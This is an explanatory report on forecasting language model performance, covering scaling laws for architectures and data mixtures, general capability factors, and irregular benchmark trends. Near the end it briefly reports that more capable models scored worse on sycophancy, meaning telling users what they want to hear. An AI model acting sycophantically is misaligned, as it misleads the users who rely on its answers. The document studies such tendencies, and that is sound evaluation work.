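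*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers favored designs that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute had been fixed, they might have looked for and found different ones. This possibility weakens the evidence that both sides draw from the historical record.

The measured trend also depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with increasing compute, with a constant twofold gain over dense ones. The series improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't improve relative to dense Transformers. The dense Transformer is the relevant comparison for forecasting the next model, since developers aren't considering training large LSTMs. Gundlach's later article, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates progress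 with data and model size held fixed at about 1.6 times a year, compared with 2.1 times in the extrapolated history.

### What small models can and cannot reveal

Small models can reveal large differences in slope. The LSTM and Performer both fell behind at sizes that a university lab could train. Small models can also reveal constant savings if they are large enough. Gundlach and colleagues found that placing normalization before each block of layers instead of after it made training about 1.87 times as efficient on a model with 3.6 million parameters. Josephson's team combined three improvements on a model with 165 million parameters and measured a 3.5-fold gain. One of them, FlashAttention, mainly makes the same arithmetic run faster, so some of that gain may be in time rather than compute.

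Lourie and colleagues tested the placement of normalization more thoroughly. They tried between 128 and 512 random combinations of settings for each design at each of three sizes, fitted trends at 4 and 34 million parameters, and checked them at 134 million. Placing normalization first gave the better trend within that range. The other placement was harder to tune at every size, which is useful to know before a large run. Researchers took nearly three years to settle the question the first time, while this experiment used about as much compute as a few runs at 1 billion parameters.

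Tests on small models are a poor way to find designs that solve problems only large models have. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs. Researchers first tested it in 2019, mostly on small models that had memory to spare, so its value was not obvious until models grew. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI.

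Between these extremes, the answer depends on how far apart the tests are. If the true gains follow Davidson's invented curve and a developer can measure each one to within 10%, tests at 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP would predict the gain at 10^25 FLOP with a one-standard-error range of about 2.1 to 7.6. Moving the second test to 10^22 FLOP would narrow the range to about 3.0 to 5.4, but that test would use ten times as much compute.

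## How does training data change the trend?

Changing the training text can affect how quickly pretraining loss falls as compute grows, and how well a model with a given pretraining loss performs on other tasks. Forecasters can model these effects separately, with one curve from compute to pretraining loss and another from pretraining loss to task performance. The best controlled evidence about data concerns the second curve.

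### Loss on one text against loss on another

Suppose someone measures the same models' losses on two texts, x and y, and both losses fall towards a floor as compute C grows:

L_x = E_x + p/C^a

L_y = E_y + q/C^b

Solving the equation for L_x to get C, and putting the result into the equation for L_y, removes compute and leaves

L_y = K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where κ = b/a and K = q/p^κ. The floors E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that any model trained on that particular pretraining text could reach on x and on y. If κ is 0.5, cutting the excess loss on x to a quarter cuts the excess loss on y to a half.

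*Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and Vyas, 2024) introduced this formula, called a shifted power law. It held for pretraining datasets ranging from pure code to no code. A version of it linked the losses of two models trained on different datasets with the same compute. A lab with a full trend for its old dataset could therefore train a few small models on a new one, fit K and κ to the pairs of losses, and convert the rest of the old curve into a prediction for the new dataset. In some settings, predicting one loss from another was more accurate than extending a single dataset's own trend.

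Those experiments used one architecture and one training recipe. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of the recipe move the curve. They trained Llama-style Transformers and Mamba state-space models and added public models, for a total of over 6,000 checkpoints. For each configuration, they collected 200 to 800 checkpoints across model sizes, training lengths and random seeds, estimated the two floors from curves of loss against compute, and then fitted K and κ. They separately changed the pretraining text, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), architecture, model size, context length and optimizer settings. If the retrained models landed on the original curve, the change had no effect on the relation between the losses.

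Changing the pretraining text shifted the fitted curve far more than any other change did. The area between the old and new curves, over a range of 0 to 2 bits per byte, was 0.22 for the text change and 0.01 or 0.02 for each of the others. An area of 0.22 over that range is an average gap of 0.11 bits per byte, roughly ten times the fitted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also directly compared Llama and Mamba models of about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training. FineWeb-Edu is web text filtered for educational content, C4 is general web text, and Pile UC is a mixed collection of text and code with the copyrighted parts removed.

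| Pretraining text | Architecture | Average loss on five general texts | Average loss on five tests | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| Pile UC | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| Pile UC | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |

The models trained on C4 and FineWeb-Edu have almost the same average loss on general text, but their average test losses differ by 0.74 for Llama and 0.87 for Mamba. The Pile UC models have the lowest loss on general text but do much worse on the tests than the FineWeb-Edu models. These results complicate proposals for companies to use loss as a shared standard, especially since the ranking of models can reverse when the validation text changes.

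Most of the gap between C4 and FineWeb-Edu comes from MMLU, whose questions resemble educational text. On the other four tests together, the gap shrinks to 0.16 for Llama and 0.36 for Mamba, while Llama and Mamba differ by 0.17 when both are trained on FineWeb-Edu. The effect of training data on the curve therefore depends heavily on how closely the pretraining text resembles the test.

### Why architecture matters less here

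Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that today's architectures may learn very similar things from the same text, but they leave the reason open. One explanation comes from a simple model of learning that Dai and Zheng (2026) build on in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*. In this model, a training text contains a long list of separate skills, a few very common and most rare, and a network with limited capacity learns the most common ones first. The text therefore sets the order of learning, and a different pretraining text changes that order. The architecture and compute set how far down the list the network gets. Two architectures that reach the same loss on the same text have learned the same skills, so they should also do equally well on other texts.

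Real networks don't follow this model exactly, and the result has exceptions. Some public models that share one table between their input and output layers deviated from the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect the sharing is the cause but did not test this. Removing duplicates from the Pile also shifted the curve slightly, although this changes the data. The optimizer comparison covered learning rates, schedules and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small). Runs with plain Adam mostly failed to converge, so the analysis excluded them.

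The controlled study by Tay and colleagues seems to contradict the result, since three of its architectures reached the same pretraining loss but scored very differently on SuperGLUE. Those architectures were further from the mainstream than Llama and Mamba, and the models were trained further on language tasks before the test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested their models without such training. They argue that other architectures are unlikely to change the result, but Tay's results are a reason to limit the claim to mainstream designs. Smaller architectural changes, such as moving the normalization layers as Lourie and colleagues did, fit the claim better.

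The experiments were also limited in scale. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models with 59 to 420 million parameters on at most 8.4 billion tokens. The largest run took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly half a million times less than a run of 10^25 FLOP. The public models go up to 20 billion parameters, but some had too few checkpoints to fit a curve.

The nine test sets cover commonsense reasoning and school or exam knowledge, and the score is the model's loss on the correct answer. The curve fitted ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, even for a Mamba model that never beat random guessing on it. A loss trend can thus give early information about a test that models cannot yet pass, but converting it into a forecast of accuracy is often unreliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found a close linear relationship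 between pretraining loss and task performance, after transformation, in only 39% of cases.

None of these results show how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss, because compute dropped out when the two equations were combined. Two architectures can therefore lie on the same curve even if one needs ten times the compute to reach each point. If a new mainstream architecture is trained on the old data, a forecaster needs a new curve from compute to loss but may be able to reuse the old curve from loss to task performance. Training on new data can change both curves.

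### Predicting loss from the mixture

Developers usually adjust the proportions of a dataset more often than they replace it. Most pretraining sets mix several domains, such as web pages, code, books and encyclopedia articles. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, extended the Chinchilla formula so that it predicts loss from these proportions too. Their additive law is

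L = E + 1/(Σ C_i h_i^γ_i) + A/N^α + B/D^β

where h_i is the share of training tokens from domain i, and the shares sum to 1. C_i measures how much that domain helps with the text on which the loss is measured, and γ_i sets how quickly the benefit of a larger share tails off. If one domain dominates the sum and its γ is 0.5, quadrupling its share halves the term. Neither N nor D appears in the term, so the mixture raises or lowers the floor, and no amount of scaling compensates for a bad one. Two mixtures give parallel curves of loss against size, and the best mixture is the same for every model.

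The joint law also lets the prefactors A and B depend on the mixture, so curves for different mixtures can cross and the best mixture can change with N and D. Shukor and colleagues also tried making the exponents α and β depend on the mixture. This lowered the average error for language models only from 1.30% to 1.21%, and slightly raised it for models trained on text and images. In these experiments, changing the mixture mainly affected the floor and the prefactors, which gives forecasters some reason to reuse exponents when only the proportions change.

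Shukor and colleagues fitted the laws to language models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on up to 46 billion tokens with different mixtures of seven domains. They then predicted the losses of 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models. The 7-billion model used about 16 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The average errors on these bigger models were:

| Text | Additive law | Joint law |
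|---|---|---|
| C4 web text | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| Common Crawl web text | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| GitHub code | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| Scientific papers | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% |
| Average | 1.39% | 1.30% |

An average error of 1.39% on a loss of about 2 is 0.028, about the fitted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. The laws are accurate enough to rule out poor mixtures, but choosing between two good ones is harder. The joint law has a slightly lower average error than the additive law only because it does better on scientific papers and Wikipedia. It does worse on the other five domains, even though it has 33 fitted numbers and the additive law has 19.

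The fitting runs took about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, four times as much as the 7-billion-parameter run they were meant to predict. Using that much compute makes sense only if the target model is much larger or trains for much longer. Fitting could take less compute, because later tests suggested that about 10 different mixtures are enough for four domains and about 20 for six or eight.

Shukor and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on the same number of tokens but with different data mixtures. The model trained on the mixture chosen to minimize predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small set of high-quality instruction data, scored 37% on MMLU. The model trained on a uniform mixture scored 30%, and the one trained on the dataset's standard proportions scored 25%, no better than guessing. On ARC-Challenge, the model trained on the standard proportions scored highest, at 43%, while those trained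 on the other mixtures scored 40%. Data alone can therefore cause a 12-point difference on a benchmark between models with the same architecture, size and token count, but the size and direction of the difference depend on the benchmark.

### How the best mixture changes with model size

Three papers from 2026 address weaknesses in these laws. Dai and Zheng explain why domains affect one another at all. In their theory, domains share basic skills but have separate specialized ones, which compete for the network's limited capacity. Raising the share of code makes code skills more valuable to learn, and the network then learns fewer rare skills from other domains. The loss on domain i is approximately

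L_i = E_i + c_i/x_i^b_i + A_i/(D × h_i)^a_i

where x_i is the capacity the network devotes to that domain. The last term is the error that remains when the network has seen a skill too few times. Without it, the theory would recommend training on exactly the mixture that the developer wants the model to be good at, which is contrary to what experiments find. With it, the best mixture gives extra weight to domains that are harder to learn.

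For 64 models with 1 billion parameters, trained on mixtures of 17 domains, this formula had an average error of 1.53% on mixtures left out of the fit, compared with 2.21% for the additive law. It also needs fewer fitted numbers, 85 instead of 595. Dai and Zheng then fitted it to models with 200 million parameters, calculated the best mixture for 700 million, and trained a model of that size on that mixture. That model did better than one trained on the best mixture for 200 million. This is direct evidence that the best mixture changes with model size, although the test covered a small change of scale.

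A different problem arises when good text runs out. A developer who wants more high-quality data than exists has to repeat it, and each repetition teaches the model less. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, a study from ByteDance, sorted web text into six quality levels and calculated how much "information" a model gains from each. Text of higher quality counts for more, and the gain from a text that the model reads R times grows in proportion to

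1 − exp(−λR / log K)

where K is the total number of training tokens and λ increases with the size of the model. Larger models learn more from each reading, so they exhaust a text sooner. The predicted loss is then a simple power law in total information.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues calculated the best mixtures for models trained on 300 billion tokens from a 500-billion-token source. The best 5% of the source is 25 billion tokens and the next 15% is 75 billion, and these sizes help determine how many times a model reads each part.

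| Model size | Share from the best 5% | Average readings | Share from the next 15% | Average readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 75.8% | 9.1 | 22.9% | 1.0 |
| 1.8 billion | 61.9% | 7.4 | 37.6% | 1.5 |
| 7 billion | 54.8% | 6.6 | 44.4% | 1.8 |

A developer who found the best mixture for the smallest model and reused it for the largest would train the largest on the top text about nine times, but the formula recommends between six and seven. This shift is a prediction, though Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested one calculated mixture on a 2.5-billion-parameter model, where it did better than the preset mixtures they compared it with. They searched 100,000 random mixtures for each case, and the same mixture came out best in several cases, so the shares are only approximate.

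The reported error averages 0.15%, with a maximum of 0.96%, for models up to 7 billion parameters. These percentages are not comparable with those of Shukor and colleagues, because the "loss" here comes from scores on five benchmarks, converted to a smoother scale. The fitted exponent is 0.0441, so doubling the information lowers the loss by only 3%, and an error of 0.96% in the loss corresponds to an error of about 22% in information. For 25 new mixtures at 1.2 billion parameters, the predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.76, which is good enough to narrow down the mixtures but not to reliably identify the best one. The power law also sets no lower limit on the loss, which makes long extrapolations risky.

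Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, tested the idea on a larger target. They trained models of different sizes on a mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. Going from the small model to the large one lowered the loss on mathematics by 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium did. For knowledge, the ratio was 4.3. If the bigger networks had simply given each subject proportionally more capacity, the ratios should have been similar. Their law therefore puts size and mixture in a single term:

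L = C + Σ K_i / (s_i^α_i × M^β_i)

Here M is the model's size and s_i is the share of the mixture that goes to hidden component i. The fit determines these components, which may not match the named datasets. According to the fitted law, the best share of knowledge data rises with model size, while the best shares of mathematics and code fall.

A newer law for choosing the training data mixture was fitted to mixture-of-experts models of up to 7 billion parameters, then used to choose a mixture for one of 55 billion. The experiments varied the mixture only during the last 20 billion tokens of training, so the result is weak evidence about the earlier, much longer part. The chosen mixture had a weighted average benchmark score of 53.2%, compared with 52.6% for the one chosen with the law of Shukor and colleagues, 51.4% for one chosen without accounting for model size, and 49.6% for one designed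 by people. A rerun with a different random seed might reverse the 0.6-point gap between the two laws, and the older law did better on both mathematics benchmarks.

Li, Gu and Zhang also studied how to divide a fixed budget of small runs among sizes. Concentrating the runs at the smallest and largest sizes, with fewer in between, gave the lowest prediction error, beating the usual practice of running the same number at every size.

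There is fairly good evidence that the best data mixture changes with model size, but ignoring the change seems to do little harm. Even Shukor and colleagues found that, for models trained on text and images, a single mixture from the additive law did about as well as mixtures chosen for each size.

### What published models show

All of these laws need the mixture as an input, and developing them required training many models. Comparing existing models takes less compute. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 92 open base models, meaning models without post-training, released between 2019 and 2024 and ranging from 11 million to 110 billion parameters. It records architecture details and the proportions of web text, code, books, reference works and academic text in the training data. It then uses a decision-tree method to predict benchmark scores, once from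 parameters and tokens alone and once with the best extra features added.

The extra features reduced the error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. For four benchmarks, the table compares the average error, in percentage points, with the error from guessing the median model's score. HumanEval tests writing short programs, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and LAMBADA tests predicting the last word of a passage.

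| Benchmark | Median guess | Parameters and tokens | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with five examples | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 |
| GSM8K | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 |
| HumanEval | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| LAMBADA | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 |

Scale accounts for most of the reduction in prediction error on MMLU, and adding data and design improves the predictions by less than half a point. On HumanEval, scale removes less than a third of the error, which makes sense because coding skill depends on how much code a model has read. Even these figures may overstate how much scale alone predicts, because models from one family often share a token count. If some of them are in the fitting set and others in the test set, the token count can identify the family and therefore its training data.

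Among the extra features, data mattered more than architecture, apart from architectural features that track model size. Models whose training data was more than about 20 to 25% code did better on HumanEval and worse on natural language tests, and a share of 15 to 25% balanced the two. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues checked this by training 460-million-parameter models on different proportions of code, and the results largely agreed. The checkpoints were early, after 10 billion tokens of training, when about 8% code was best for language tasks alone.

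The catalogue can suggest causes but can't establish them, because developers change many things at once and design choices often rise and fall in popularity together. It contains few models above 50 billion parameters and no mixtures of experts. Decision trees also can't extrapolate beyond the model sizes in their training data, so the method is better for studying why existing models differ than for forecasting how a larger one will perform.

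*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) also shows differences between model families. It compares a model's average uncertainty at each step, as it writes its own text, with its loss on text written by people. The two should be equal, but in practice uncertainty grows as the model writes, because it keeps building on its own small mistakes. The paper plots the gap against model size on logarithmic axes and fits an exponent for each family. An exponent of zero means that the gap does not shrink as models get larger.

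| Families | Exponent on ordinary text | Exponent on code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Pythia (older) | about 0.0 | about −0.2 |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 (newer) | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |

For the newer families, a model with ten times as many parameters has a gap about 26% smaller on ordinary text and 55% smaller on code. For the older families, the gap is no smaller on ordinary text and 37% smaller on code. The effect of size on the gap therefore differs between families, although the Llama 2 fit uses only three model sizes. These exponents don't describe loss or capability, so they can't be used in a scaling trend for either.

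Cao and colleagues suspect that the exponent differs between model families because of their training data, particularly a late stage of pretraining on better but less varied text. Their theory can't explain the difference because it predicts the exponent from how common rare words are in the test text, which was the same for every family. Testing the suspicion would require knowing what each model was trained on, but the training details are public only for Pythia.

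Undisclosed data also limits the study of 92 models, because many entries in its catalogue are blank. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues partly worked around this by having each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and sorting them by type. Where the real proportions were known, the share of web-like text in these samples had a correlation of 0.92 with the share in the training data. Finer features of style matched the training data less well, and the method can't show how often a developer repeated a text or how the mixture changed during training. For a new closed model, an outside forecaster usually lacks even the rough proportions that a mixture law requires.

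## Do different abilities improve together?

A model that scores well on one benchmark usually scores well on others. If abilities always improved together, a forecaster could describe each model with a single number and use it to predict every score, including on tests nobody had run yet. Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. Researchers now apply these methods to language models, treating each model as a test-taker.

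### Components in a small table of scores

Suppose four models take three benchmarks. The scores below are invented, with the log-odds of each score in brackets.

| Model | Knowledge | Coding | Mathematics | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% (−1.5) | 27% (−1.0) | 12% (−2.0) | −1.5 |
| B | 38% (−0.5) | 27% (−1.0) | 50% (0.0) | −0.5 |
| C | 62% (0.5) | 50% (0.0) | 73% (1.0) | 0.5 |
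| D | 82% (1.5) | 88% (2.0) | 73% (1.0) | 1.5 |

Principal component analysis first finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Here that is the plain average of the three log-odds, which accounts for 88% of the total variance (a measure of how widely the values spread). The second component is the most variable sum that is uncorrelated with the average. Here it is coding minus mathematics, which accounts for the other 12%. Models A and D score +1 on it, and B and C score −1. These two components, or capability dimensions, reproduce all three columns exactly. Real tables are noisier, so researchers often keep only the components that are larger than those they find in a table of random numbers of the same size.

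Even with a share of 88%, a forecaster who knew only the averages would miss the coding scores by 6 to 12 points. The forecasts would be 18%, 38%, 62% and 82%, while the actual scores are 27%, 27%, 50% and 88%. Each miss is 0.5 log-odds, which is equivalent to a 3.6-fold difference in compute for a model family that gains 0.9 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute.

Factor analysis, a related method, assumes that each test score combines a few shared abilities, called factors, with something specific to that test. A test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor, and the loading squared is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains.

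### Studies of a general factor

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, collected scores on 12 tests from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. They removed near-copies and models no longer on the site, which left 591 of the original 3,862 models. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor explained 66% of the variance, but a model with only that factor fitted badly, so they added another for knowledge and reading. The general factor kept rising with model size, while the knowledge and reading factor stopped rising at about 15 to 20 billion parameters. They warn that their narrow choice of tests may have inflated the general factor. Three of the tests were groups of MMLU subjects that correlated with each other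 at 0.98 or more.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and text prediction. The factors explained 82% of the variance, but the fit was poor because the sample was so small. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on text prediction. Ruan and colleagues also needed three components, which explain about 97% of the variance in their data.

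The general factor also appears in newer data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor underlying the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The factor explained 75% of the variance, and every loading was above 0.76. A loading of 0.76 still leaves 42% of a benchmark's variance unexplained.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, also examined what remains beyond the general component, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on the benchmarks. The second was only slightly larger than chance would produce, with positive weights on tests of operating a computer or working as an agent and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models highest on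 it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The analysis filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which probably strengthens whatever patterns the models share.

The article offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores, so improving it raises them all. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and rise together because developers invest in all of them. The article treats the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent explanation. If that explanation is right, the correlations between abilities in past models will last only as long as developers keep investing in the same mix of abilities, and calibrations that rely on them could fail when priorities change.

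### Why the number of components changes

The share of variance that the first component explains depends on which models are in the table. If the four invented models were twice as far apart in average log-odds but kept their strengths in coding or mathematics, the average would explain 97% of the variance. If they were half as far apart, it would explain 65%. The coding forecasts would miss by 0.5 log-odds in both cases.

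Real data show the same effect. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. Newer models are better at almost everything, so Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's trend over time, and the share fell to 77%. On a set of four benchmarks, the share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 and 64% for models released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The later group contains only four models, so this drop is suggestive at best.

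Krakauer also removed the first component and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, which he interprets as specialization beneath the general factor. Most of this negative correlation results from removing the component. When the first component weights five benchmarks almost equally, as it did here, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, which makes the average correlation close to −0.25. Krakauer's average was −0.24. It is more informative that hard mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school mathematics with short programs.

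Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 within a category such as coding or mathematics and 0.68 across categories. It warns that benchmarks that cover models from many years will correlate strongly with each other, because models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test.

Model size can have the same effect as release date. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a University of Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. When Kearns built a model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, the dominant factor disappeared. The model's capability estimates also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than Ruan and colleagues' method did.

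*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured how each factor changes with model size, using answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. The analysis let each answer depend on a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark, and it controlled for who submitted the model and its post-training. Reliability in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the slope is stable.

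| Factor | Change per tenfold increase in parameters | Reliability of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| MATH, hardest level | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| BBH (mixed hard tasks) | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −0.08 | 0.39 |

Larger models follow instructions better even though the slope for the IFEval factor is near zero, because the improvement comes through the general factor. The IFEval factor depends mostly on post-training. Models set up for instructions in a chat format were 1.82 higher on it and 1.03 lower on the MuSR factor. A forecaster who knows only a new model's size could therefore get its general level about right and still be far off on IFEval. Many of the 4,000 models are modified copies of a few base models, so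 they provide less independent evidence than 4,000 separately trained models would.

### The errors left by a single number

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried the simplest possible forecast. They gave each of 179 models one capability number C and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty D and a slope α, and fitted

log-odds of score = α × (C − D)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The fit's average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The typical errors are therefore 54% and 44% of the standard deviation of the scores, or about 11 and 9 points on a benchmark where that standard deviation is 20 points. The fit used these same scores, so errors on new models are probably larger.

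The prediction errors also depend on the developer. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing problems in real software, the predictions were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. More data on other developers' models would not remove these errors, because they are specific to the developer of the model being predicted.

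### Irregular trends on single tasks

A single number assumes that every benchmark improves smoothly as models get better. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, the 2025 reanalysis by Lourie and colleagues, tests this assumption on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. It asks whether the score y follows

y = a × exp(c × x) + b

where x is the loss on a fixed validation text. If it does, plotting y against exp(c × x) gives a straight line that a forecaster can extend. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, came close to this. The other 28 fell into five groups:

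- Inverse: scores get worse as the loss improves.
- Nonmonotonic: scores change direction, for example by rising and then falling.
- Noisy: scores improve, but with so much scatter that the trend is hard to pin down.
- Trendless: scores have no clear relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough: scores stay low for a long time and then rise steeply, in an S-shape.

The 39% figure comes from a strict test. The log-odds line might instead predict some breakthrough tasks if at least a few of the reference models have reached the steep part of the curve. While every model is still near the floor, no formula can predict when performance will start to rise.

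The relationship between loss and test performance also depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 web text with models trained on RedPajama, which mixes web text with other sources, including code. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to performance on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. When they measured loss on a collection of 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better at HellaSwag than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models appeared better at a given loss when it was measured on C4, but the C4 models appeared better when it was measured on code.

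Both comparisons used the same test scores and differed only in the horizontal axis. A likely reason is that a model trained mostly on web text must be quite strong overall before it predicts code well. It would then predict ordinary English better than a model that had the same loss on code but had seen more code in training. A curve that predicts scores from loss is therefore hard to transfer between training datasets unless the validation text favors neither.

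Trends can even differ between two careful studies of the same task. Lourie and colleagues compared the data from Gadre and colleagues with 200 checkpoints from a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues, whose models had 20 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured all the models' losses on C4. Of the 10 tasks that both studies used, three showed clearly different trends:

| Task | Gadre and colleagues | Magnusson and colleagues | Possible reason |
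|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Changes direction | Clean trend | Different number of answer choices |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | Trend visible | No trend | Second set of models spans too narrow a range of loss |
| MMLU | Rises | Rises, with a different shape and amount of noise | Differences in architecture, prompts and question format |

Lourie and colleagues excluded another of the 10 tasks, SIQA, from their analysis because the software that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their tests had the wrong answer key. The BoolQ result suggests that some of the "trendless" tasks would show a trend if researchers tested more widely spaced models. Lourie and colleagues say their result describes current practice, which better measurement might improve. They add that the two sources of data may share biases that they missed.

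### How both findings can hold

Factor studies find that most differences between models lie along one dimension, but most individual tasks in the 2025 reanalysis did not follow a predictable curve. An invented example with two benchmarks shows how both findings can be true.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 20% | 5% |
| 10^21 | 30% | 6% |
| 10^22 | 40% | 7% |
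| 10^23 | 50% | 8% |
| 10^24 | 60% | 45% |
| 10^25 | 70% | 85% |

The models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, and the ordinary correlation between the scores is 0.85. When both sets of scores are rescaled to the same spread, the first principal component explains 92% of the variance. But a forecaster with only the four smallest models would see Y rising by one point per tenfold increase in compute and would predict 9% and 10% for the two largest, which is 36 and 75 points too low. A correlation describes only models that have already been tested, and it can be high even when the shape of the curve makes extrapolation very inaccurate.

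Averaging also hides irregular growth. If each of 46 tasks strayed independently from a shared trend by 10 points, their average would stray by only about 1.5 points. The general factor is a kind of average, so it can rise smoothly while scores on many of the tasks behind it do not. The range of models compared also matters, as the BoolQ result shows. Two frontier models released in the same month may have nearly the same general ability, in which case most of the difference between their scores on a benchmark comes from specialization and noise.

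The two findings are compatible, but they support different forecasts. The evidence for a general factor is good enough to justify predicting a new model's average over many tests, or its rough rank. The reanalysis is a reason to distrust a forecast for a single task unless some tested models already score well above the floor on it. Its evidence comes from controlled experiments on small models, so the share of tasks that improve irregularly could be quite different in frontier models.

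### Abilities that matter to safety evaluators

People who test models for danger usually care about particular abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or working alone for long periods, and about tendencies such as sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety track general capability, and found that around half do. Scores for bias, resistance to adaptive attacks and how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy were only weakly related to capability. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and weaponization risk. These results show the direction of the trends in 2024 models, but a forecast would also need their slopes.

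A model's general capability score predicts fairly well how long a task it can complete alone. This length is called the model's time horizon, and it is measured by how long people need for the tasks that the model completes at a chosen success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models with known horizons and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified alone had a negative R², which means its predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

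Cybersecurity is harder to cover with a general score, since Epoch AI's general index, which builds on the same method, contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate cyber index with 34 extra benchmarks, alongside indexes for mathematics and software engineering. These indexes can show a sudden jump by one model, but they can't show whether cyber ability has improved faster than mathematics, because the method scales every index to grow at the same overall pace.

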